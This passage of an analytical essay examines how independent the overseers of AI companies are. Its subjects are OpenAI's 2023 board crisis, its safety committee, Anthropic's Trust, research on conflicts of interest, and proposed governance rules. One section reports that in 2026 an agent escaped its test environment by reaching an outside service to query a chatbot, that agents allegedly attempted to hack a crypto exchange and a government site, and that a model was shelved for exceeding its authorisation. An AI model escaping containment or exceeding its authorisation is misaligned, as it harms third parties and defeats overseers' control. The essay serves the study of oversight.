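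Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Patricia Lenkov, a recruiter of directors, told MacLellan that the new board needed to communicate its "unequivocal support for Sam Altman". This was reasonable advice for calming a company in uproar, but it is odd for overseers to begin by declaring such support for the executive they oversee.

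The law firm WilmerHale carried out the outside review that Taylor later cited against Toner. The review finished in March 2024 and attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, as Stokel-Walker recalls. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The review is useful but not conclusive, because directors who owed their seats to the settlement commissioned it and OpenAI published only a summary.

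So the old board may have been wrong to dismiss Altman, in which case the staff corrected a mistake. But the pressure that brought him back did not depend on whether the directors were right, because the staff would have had jobs waiting at Microsoft even if the directors' reasons had been excellent. These directors were willing to act against management but not able to. Having no shares may well have made them more willing. The New York Times reported that week that when executives warned that the company could fall apart, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, an answer it is hard to imagine a large shareholder giving.

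### Deferring and being overridden

An overseer who defers to management can look the same to outsiders as one who acts and loses, because management gets its way in both cases, but the remedies differ. An overseer who defers may need better information, more courage or fewer friends in management. One whom staff and investors override may need none of these, and would gain more from allies, a clear public explanation, or a successor ready to run the company.

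Cases where overseers are overridden are also more visible than cases where they defer. Newspapers reported Altman's dismissal within hours, but a committee that reads a reassuring summary and moves on leaves a line in unpublished minutes. Anyone judging from public cases will therefore overestimate how often overseers are overridden compared with how often they defer.

Overseers can also defer because they expect to be overridden. Suppose an overseer values a successful intervention at 10 and a failed one at −5, counting the quarrel and the lost seat. If the chance of success is H, acting is worth 10H − 5(1 − H), which is positive only if H is above one third. An overseer who puts H at 0.4 will therefore act, while one who puts it at 0.3 will keep quiet. The events of November 2023 gave every later overseer at OpenAI a reason to lower that estimate. If one of them now stays silent, an outsider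 might attribute it to timidity when the overseer realistically expects to lose.

### Kolter's testimony

Zico Kolter testified under oath in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for delays. Kolter is not known to own any shares in OpenAI, so his testimony is the best evidence that overseers without shares do act there under its present chief executive. In the part of the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he also mentioned a "final review", which suggests that models normally go to the committee before release and that management therefore has to wait for its answer.

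The trial setting is a reason for some caution. Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, so evidence that the nonprofit could still delay a product helped the defence. Piedmont Exedra reported that another witness, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave testimony suggesting the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the jury was not deciding whether the committee had been strict enough.

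Kolter's account also doesn't show how many delays the committee should have asked for, so we can't tell whether two formal delays were most of those warranted or only a small fraction. He described them as requests, although the committee can require a delay, and said management did not resist them.

The committee does have an indirect stake. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of the company, about $2 billion. The Foundation's directors would lose no money personally, but some of them might think of the medical research it could have funded. The committee asked for delays anyway, which suggests that people with an indirect stake do not always stay silent.

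### Who stopped OpenAI's training in 2026

OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models in the summer and autumn of 2026, and shelved a model it had planned to release. People want overseers for decisions like these, which raises the question of whether any overseer was involved.

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | Who appears in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July, for two weeks | Some training and evaluation | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a model called Astra was dangerously good at hacking | The company |
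| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got out of its test environment | The company and its researchers |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not keep reliably to what it was authorised to do | The company and its researchers |

OpenAI explained the first pause in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face incident and, separately, preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that level. If so, a rule that management had written in advance did part of what people expect an overseer to do. But the rule was incomplete, because,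 as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI had never specified which safeguards such a model would need and had to improvise them.

By 28 August OpenAI had restarted its largest training run. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a service that looks up web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, who leads some of OpenAI's preparedness work, announcing that the most capable models would stay switched off until the company had hardened its systems. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

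OpenAI shelved the model three days after that pause was announced. It attributed the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

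No public account appears to show the Safety and Security Committee asking for any of these decisions, though it may have done so in private. OpenAI had named the committee in July when describing its response to the Hugging Face incident, and with politicians demanding tighter controls, it would have had good reason to say so if the committee had ordered a halt. OpenAI's silence makes it somewhat more likely that management acted first and the committee agreed.

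The committee could properly have agreed to the pauses, because an overseer who accepts management's decision to stop is deferring without neglecting any duty. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether the committee is independent. The decisions to restart are a better test, because management wanted to go ahead and every extra week was expensive. OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviewed the August restart. If the committee approved the restart, it would be useful to know what evidence it asked for about the controls that failed in September.

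The reports mention one outside evaluator, Transluce, which said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either attempt when Kahn and Condon wrote. Transluce could not pause anything, but it helped other people learn of possible problems. Many of the failures in the Hugging Face case began with people not learning of problems.

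### People who acted against their own shares

The researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra are also evidence that people can act independently despite having a financial stake. OpenAI pays its researchers partly in equity, so many of them probably had a financial interest in a successful release, but they still objected. Management listened to them, even though it has the same interest.

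Shareholders also lose money when a model causes a disaster, so they have some reason to delay a risky one. Suppose a delay would cost them 1 per cent of the company's value and a serious incident would cost them 20 per cent. A selfish shareholder would accept the delay if it made an incident at least 5 percentage points less likely. If an incident would also do outsiders nine times as much harm as it did shareholders, then counting everyone's losses, the delay is worth it for a reduction of only half a point. A shareholder and the public will therefore agree about very dangerous models and very safe ones, but disagree when a delay would cut the risk by between half a point and 5 points. An overseer's shares could matter most in that range.

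Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman is a clearer example, since it endangered the value of his own holding almost immediately. But on the Monday he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the staff letter. Toner and McCauley, who had no shares, did not publicly recant. Sutskever's financial stake may have changed his mind, but so may the eight years he had spent building the company, his daily work with the people who were threatening to leave, or seeing the company fall apart.

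Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, risked more. When he resigned in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. If he refused, he stood to lose his vested equity, which he said was worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He refused anyway. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so he did not lose his. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

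These cases refute the strict claim that nobody with a stake can act against management. But they are poor evidence that stakes don't matter, because people hear about the employee who refused to sign and not about those who signed and kept quiet. OpenAI would hardly have bothered with its old agreement unless it expected most people to keep their equity rather than speak. Kokotajlo was also an employee deciding whether to speak about a company he was leaving, whereas a director with shares stays and has to judge ambiguous evidence clearly every month.

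### How a stake changes what people see

Several experiments suggest that this is harder than it seems, because conflicts of interest change people's honest opinions. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured motorcyclist, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before bargaining over a settlement for real money, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

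All the students read the same file and had a financial incentive to guess honestly, but those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 higher on average than those playing the defendant. When students learned their side only after reading the file, the gap shrank to about $7,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent. Much of the bias seems to have arisen while students were reading. A director who sells their shares the day before a vote may therefore still be biased from having read six months of test reports as an owner.

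In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a fictional company that was for sale. Some acted as auditors for the buyer or the seller, and although their job was to be impartial, their valuations favoured their client. Their private valuations leaned the same way even when the researchers rewarded accuracy, so the auditors apparently believed what they had reported. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes a similar bias among professionals. In that study, 139 working auditors judged several doubtful pieces of accounting. They were about 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for an outside firm.

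The strongest case for barring overseers from holding equity is that owning shares can bias even honest directors without their noticing. These directors can't correct for the bias and will sincerely say that the shares made no difference, so a company can't solve the problem just by choosing honest people.

However, the auditors in the later experiments owned no stake in the client. They leaned towards the client because they were on its side, in one case only in their imagination. So the research that supports having no financial stake also suggests that this is not enough. An overseer whom management chose, briefs and regularly thanks may come to feel that they are on management's side too.

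The experiments are limited because most participants were students playing for small sums, and nobody's reputation was at risk. Bias of this kind also needs ambiguous evidence. If a model broke into the mock hospital in all 20 attempts, shareholders and non-shareholders would probably agree about what that showed. They are more likely to differ if it succeeded in 3 of 20, under conditions easier than those at a real hospital. AI overseers mostly see ambiguous evidence like this.

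### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders cannot know whether Sutskever's shares affected his change of mind, and he may not know himself. That question does not arise for Toner, who had no financial stake. Having no stake is an advantage even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because it leaves outsiders with one fewer explanation to consider.

How much it helps for overseers to hold no shares depends on their other reasons for deferring. Suppose 80 per cent of proposed releases are safe, and that a good overseer approves only those while a deferential one approves everything. If half of the overseers with shares are deferential, the group will approve 90 per cent of releases, and 11 per cent of the approved models will be dangerous. If only a tenth of overseers without shares are deferential, 2.4 per cent of the models they approve will be dangerous. But if friendship, career hopes and lack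 of time leave 40 per cent of them deferential anyway, the figure is 9 per cent, and their approval should reassure the public little more than approval from shareholders would.

A company could instead let overseers hold shares and disclose their holdings, so that outsiders can discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested a version of this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of a jar of coins from a distance, with help from an adviser who could examine it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the guesser knew about their incentive. Guessers who knew discounted the advice too little, and guessed higher than those who had not been warned. Perhaps the advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount,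 or felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

The result with coins in a jar comes from a setting very different from AI safety, but it suggests that disclosing a stake is a poor substitute for not having one. So when outsiders cannot see how an overseer behaves, having no financial stake is close to necessary for the overseer to appear independent. A ban on owning any shares would rule out even a holding of a few hundred dollars, which no sensible person would worry about, but it is simple to check and avoids arguments about how much is too much.

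It would matter less whether overseers had a financial stake if their dealings with management were public. Few people would care whether Kolter owned shares if they could read what his committee had asked for, when it had asked, and how management had replied.

### Overseers with nothing at stake

Some investors would argue that having no stake makes oversight worse, because an overseer who gains nothing if the company does well and loses nothing if it does badly has little reason to work hard, and may skim the papers and approve whatever is on the agenda. In the four-step calculation, if giving up shares raises willingness from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers L by making the overseer lazier, the chance of a check falls overall once L is below about 0.28. At L = 0.25, for instance, the chance is 0.108, slightly below the original 0.12.

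Research on company boards provides some support for this view. *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover* (1999), by Sanjai Bhagat, Dennis Carey and Charles Elson, found that poorly performing companies were more likely to replace their chief executives when outside directors owned more of the stock. Directors with larger holdings seem to have watched management more closely, though directors may also buy more shares in companies where they expect to have influence.

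But those directors were protecting the value of their shares, and dismissing a bad chief executive usually does that. Owning shares gives a director much less reason to look for a danger that would mainly harm people outside the company, and may make the director prefer not to find one. The public needs AI overseers to look for such dangers, and giving them shares is an awkward way to motivate them to do it.

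Overseers without shares have sometimes worked hard. Toner checked what Altman had told her about safety approvals, and the DeepMind Health reviewers commissioned their own tests while they were still unpaid. Concern for their reputation, belief in the mission and conscience can all lead overseers to check the details, though these motives are less dependable than pay, and some of them also make people defer to management.

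Pay can encourage effort without creating a stake in the outcome. In *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira found that directors were less likely to miss board meetings when the attendance fee was higher, even though it averaged only about $1,000, a trivial sum for most of them. Anthropic could pay its trustees this way and keep them financially disinterested. The fee would get them to attend meetings but would not make them read the test reports beforehand.

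## Rules that could make overseers more independent

An attendance fee costs a company almost nothing, but most other rules that would make overseers more independent would take away some of management's current control.

### Information that does not pass through management

In the hacking example, "3 of 20 attempts" became "limited help to novices" because the result reached the committee only through people who wanted to release the model. Under a direct reporting line, the head of safety testing would meet the overseers on fixed dates with no executive in the room, and any member of the safety staff could write to them. At Anthropic, the natural recipient of these reports is the board's existing safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and the Trust elected both.

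The best evidence on reporting directly to the board comes from banks. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that shares fell less during the crisis at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Cautious banks may be more likely to choose that arrangement, so the study cannot show how much the reporting line itself helped. Direct reporting also takes up board members' time. If staff raise 100 concerns a year and each takes one member an hour, they use up about a third of the 288 hours a year that an ordinary committee of four has.

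Staff will not use a reporting line if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some staff, but only those whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law roughly defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share what it receives with their officers and directors every quarter.

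That last requirement does not cover several of the people who most need the reports. Anthropic's trustees are not directors of Anthropic, and neither Zico Kolter nor Paul Christiano is a director of OpenAI's for-profit company. The law does not stop either company from sending them the reports, and adding them to the distribution list would be one of the easiest reforms available. SB 53 also does not include outside evaluators such as METR among its protected recipients. An engineer with a result of 3 in 20 might also reasonably doubt that it amounts to a catastrophic risk.

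Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed more of them than auditors or the SEC did. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. In health care, where informants can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. A reward would probably produce more reports, including more bad ones, and would give the informant the kind of financial stake Anthropic took away from its trustees.

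A right to commission tests can help overseers find problems that no employee has noticed. The DeepMind Health panel used its budget to commission such tests. Anthropic's trustees can reportedly ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer. This is a good start, but reviewing a report is narrower than testing a model. Tests use computing time and may expose secrets to more people. An overseer could limit both by picking one safety claim at random each quarter and paying someone to check it, so management wouldn't know which claim would be next.

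### Appointment, terms and removal

On the figures used earlier, a company that chooses overseers who seem agreeable can cut the share who would stop a risky release from 40 per cent to 22 per cent. An outside body that ignored agreeableness when choosing overseers would restore the share to 40 per cent. Companies may prefer a compromise in which outsiders nominate candidates and the company chooses among them, but this achieves little.

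| Who chooses | Share of overseers who would stop the release |
|---|---|
| The company, from all candidates | 22 per cent |
| The company, from an outside shortlist of three | 26 per cent |
| An outside body, whose first choice the company may reject once | 30 per cent |
| An outside body alone | 40 per cent |

Letting a company choose from a shortlist of three does little to make overseers more independent, because at least one of the candidates will seem agreeable about 90 per cent of the time. A company that wants a say should get a single veto and leave the choice to others.

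The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, holds office under a combination of these rules. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The head serves a single fifteen-year term, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment or for listed causes such as neglect of duty.

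There is decent evidence that limiting overseers to a single term makes them more independent. Chinese directors who could serve another term dissented less than colleagues who could not. Joanna Shepherd's *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009) similarly found that American state judges who needed politicians to reappoint them sided with the government more often, unless they were close to compulsory retirement. Anthropic's trustees depend on each other for reappointment, so a single term of, say, six years would mainly free them from having to please the colleagues who get on best with management.

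Rules on removal can also protect a director from the overseers. One of the Trust's four seats on Anthropic's board belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for that seat and put it to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trustees try to remove that director without cause. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee. The trustees can therefore fill only three of seven seats without risking a challenge, one short of a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, had already answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects most of the board.

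A rule could make trustees more independent by letting them replace any of their directors freely and by allowing trustees to be removed only for misconduct, incapacity or neglect. Someone outside the company, perhaps a court, would have to decide what counted as neglect.

### Directors who answer to public investors

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed a more thorough answer to the problem of selection in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017). They wrote about companies where one owner has enough votes to choose the whole board. Independent directors at these companies are supposed to protect the other investors from the owner, for instance when the company buys something from the owner. But the owner decides who joins the board and who stays on it, so a director gains nothing by opposing the owner.

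Bebchuk and Hamdani wanted boards to include some "enhanced-independence" directors whose seats depend at least partly on public investors, meaning the shareholders other than the controller. Those investors might elect these directors, veto their appointment, or decide whether they stay. The directors would have a central role only in decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of public investors, and the controller could run the rest of the business as before. Judges would give less weight to approval from directors whom the controller alone had chosen. Italy already reserves board seats for minority shareholders' candidates, and Israel requires minority support for certain outside directors.

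The closest evidence comes from Israel, which in 2011 let minority shareholders veto pay packages for controlling owners and their relatives. Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh found in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020) that this pay fell and that some of the executives resigned or worked for nothing. The veto works well there because the shareholders who hold it have their own money at stake.

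Although the proposal seems to fit Anthropic, where the founders are the controllers in ordinary votes, it would make directors answer to public investors, who may want a risky model released even sooner than the founders do. To protect people outside the company, someone else would have to take the investors' role in voting on directors. The whole world cannot vote on a director, but a panel of citizens chosen by lot or a few institutions with no business in AI could.

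Limiting the special directors to conflicted decisions is easier to apply to AI companies. A company could list in advance the decisions in which safety and revenue are most likely to conflict, such as releasing a model that failed a test or restarting training after an escape. Only directors whom management had no part in choosing would make those decisions.

### Disagreement inside the room

Choosing overseers from varied backgrounds can weaken both their friendships with management and the beliefs they share with it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, describes AI executives as living in "echo chambers" where they really think their work is good for humanity. A trustee from a patients' group or a trade union is less likely to have spent a decade among AI executives.

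In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale asked groups of students from the same fraternity or sorority to solve a murder mystery, and a newcomer joined each group. The groups found the right suspect 60 per cent of the time if the newcomer came from a different house, and 29 per cent if the newcomer came from their own. Yet the mixed groups felt less confident and thought they had worked together less well. Overseers who judge meetings by how smoothly they went may therefore prefer the ones that lead to worse decisions.

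Another easy rule is to assign one member to argue against each release. This may help when everybody would otherwise agree, but Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people thought better when someone really disagreed than when someone played the part. Inviting a real critic would be better, and that person might also be less willing to give up the argument.

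Overseers who must write down their reasons can less easily approve a model just because everyone seemed comfortable. But in a 1999 research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who know their audience's views tend to shift their own towards them. People think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. A committee that sends its reasons only to the chief executive could therefore become more deferential. To counter this, it could publish them a year later, with secrets removed.

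Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees could add a few pages recording which major decisions they advised on, what they recommended, and whether the company followed the advice.

### Later jobs and recusals

Making trustees wait two years before joining the company could weaken their incentive to keep management happy. Suppose a trustee sees a 10 per cent chance that friendly relations will lead to a post there worth $2 million to them. That chance is worth $200,000. After a two-year wait, the company would usually have hired somebody else, so the chance might fall to 2 per cent, which is worth $40,000.

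American law already imposes cooling-off periods in finance. Senior bank examiners often cannot work for a bank they examined for a year after leaving the regulator, and an audit firm generally cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. There is little direct evidence of how much these rules change behaviour.

A waiting period is easier to justify for trustees than for the SEC's lawyers, who can become stricter when they hope to get a job in the industry. A two-year wait would have kept Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar out of his job at Anthropic until August 2028. It would also have deprived the company of someone well suited to the work. Good candidates might be deterred from becoming trustees if serving a one-year term limited their careers for another two years.

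Published recusals would be much less burdensome. A trustee who began talking to the company about a job would withdraw from all discussion of the company's directors, and the Trust would publish the date of the recusal. This goes further than disclosure alone, because the person with the conflict no longer takes part. But publishing the date might reveal private job talks that came to nothing, so the notice could wait until the talks had ended.

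### Staff, counsel and money

Anthropic's audit committee already has most of the legal support that its trustees seem to lack. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed American company has been able to hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee thinks appropriate. The committee must also set up a way for employees to report doubts about the accounts anonymously. Overseers therefore have better legal support when they suspect a false invoice than when they suspect a false safety test. A contract would be enough to extend the same terms to the trustees and to OpenAI's committee.

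Overseers' having their own lawyers matters because the company's lawyers work for the company. The company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide the yearly training for directors who sit on both OpenAI boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. The restructuring agreements let the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, so the state may be better able to get outside advice than the committee is.

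A formula should set the overseers' budget, since a company can otherwise punish overseers who challenge it by approving less money the next year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, 0.01% of revenue would give the trustees about $6.7 million a year, enough for a dozen well-paid staff and some outside tests.

Evidence from banking suggests that the extra attention would be useful. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar American banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The ones among the largest in their supervisory district received more of the supervisors' time. Their loans were less risky, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

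Facebook, now Meta, guaranteed its Oversight Board's budget when it created the board to review decisions about users' posts. In 2019 it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The board hired its own staff and has overturned most of the decisions it reviewed. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hateful speech and ended fact-checking in the United States, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure. The guaranteed money had made the board willing and able to check individual posts, where being overruled mattered little to Meta, but gave it no power over the larger policy changes.

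### Auditing by AVERI's standards

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, wants outside auditors to do much of the checking of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues set out its proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would get deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish, and would test whether the companies' claims about safety and security are true. They would examine each company as a whole, as well as its models. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself.

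Because "audited" could mean almost anything, the proposals define four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on the company's honesty. It is close to the best of current practice. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

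AVERI's safeguards against companies choosing their own auditors include disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, cooling-off periods, and ways of paying auditors that depend less on the company they audit. These would reduce a company's influence over an auditor once the work began. But as long as audits are voluntary, a company can still choose the firm it expects to be most lenient, much as Gujarat's plants did.

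Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will demand audits. An insurer that would pay for a disaster has good reason to pick a strict auditor, just as a mortgage lender sends its own valuer to a house instead of trusting the seller's. But insurers will care less about harms too large for them to cover, so the auditor for those would have to be chosen by a regulator or by lottery. High-level audits would also be expensive and would give more people access to secrets worth stealing.

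### What stricter rules can damage

Rules that distance overseers from management can leave them with less expertise and less candour from executives. In Adams and Ferreira's model, executives tell a tougher board less, which is a reason to adopt rules on overseers' access to information before or alongside rules on distance. A permanent ban on former employees would have kept Christiano off OpenAI's committee, which needed somebody like him. A three-year limit like Nasdaq's would have let him join, since he left OpenAI in 2021.

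Overseers appointed by outsiders may defer to those outsiders instead of to management. If the federal government had named Anthropic's trustees in early 2026, when the Pentagon was blacklisting the company's technology, it could have used them to win that dispute. Those trustees might also have cared more about military uses than about safety. If five different bodies each appointed one trustee, and at most one of those bodies belonged to the government, it would be harder for anyone to control a majority, but the trustees might agree on very little.

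Long terms protect poor overseers as well as good ones. If one appointee in five is lazy or foolish, about two-thirds of five-member bodies will contain at least one. But only about 6 per cent will have a majority of them, so a body that decides by majority can usually tolerate secure terms. Giving a lone overseer a fifteen-year term is riskier.

Independent overseers may also be wrong. Fried argues, in the paper that Fortune describes, that OpenAI's old directors hurt investors and their own cause, so that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". He may be right about the outcome. Better information, counsel and a prepared public explanation might have led those directors to a different decision, or helped them defend the one they made. But none of this would help overseers with bad judgment, and rules that make them harder to remove would make their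 mistakes last longer.

### Questions for any oversight body

Readers can ask the same questions of any body that oversees an AI company. The answers here describe the public record in early December 2026. They come mainly from Morley and colleagues, loops and 凤凰网 for the Trust, and from Not For Private Gain and Stokel-Walker for OpenAI's committee.

| Question | The Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
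|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | The OpenAI Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company |
| How long do they serve, and who can remove them early? | One year, renewable; early removal not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who can overrule or end it? | Employees, on one of its four board seats; 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders can end it after the founders' control lapses | Not disclosed |
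| What may it see? | What it reasonably requests, with exceptions, and notice of some major steps | It reviews safety and security processes; detailed rights not disclosed |
| Can safety staff report to it directly? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Whom does it employ? | Not disclosed | No dedicated staff on the public record |
| Who sets its budget? | Not disclosed | The company must supply reasonable resources; amount not disclosed |
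| Can members join the company afterwards? | One did in August 2026; any waiting period not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Can it stop a release? | No, it can only change directors | Yes, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds |
| Does it publish its reasons? | A commentary in the company's annual report | None published |
| Has it ever said no? | Not disclosed | It formally requested two delays; models and dates not disclosed |

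Undisclosed answers may still be good ones. The trustees may, for example, have excellent lawyers who haven't been mentioned publicly. But few of the missing answers would help a competitor or a hacker. Anthropic's trustees could answer the last question in one sentence. Kolter answered it in open court, and nothing suggests that this harmed OpenAI.
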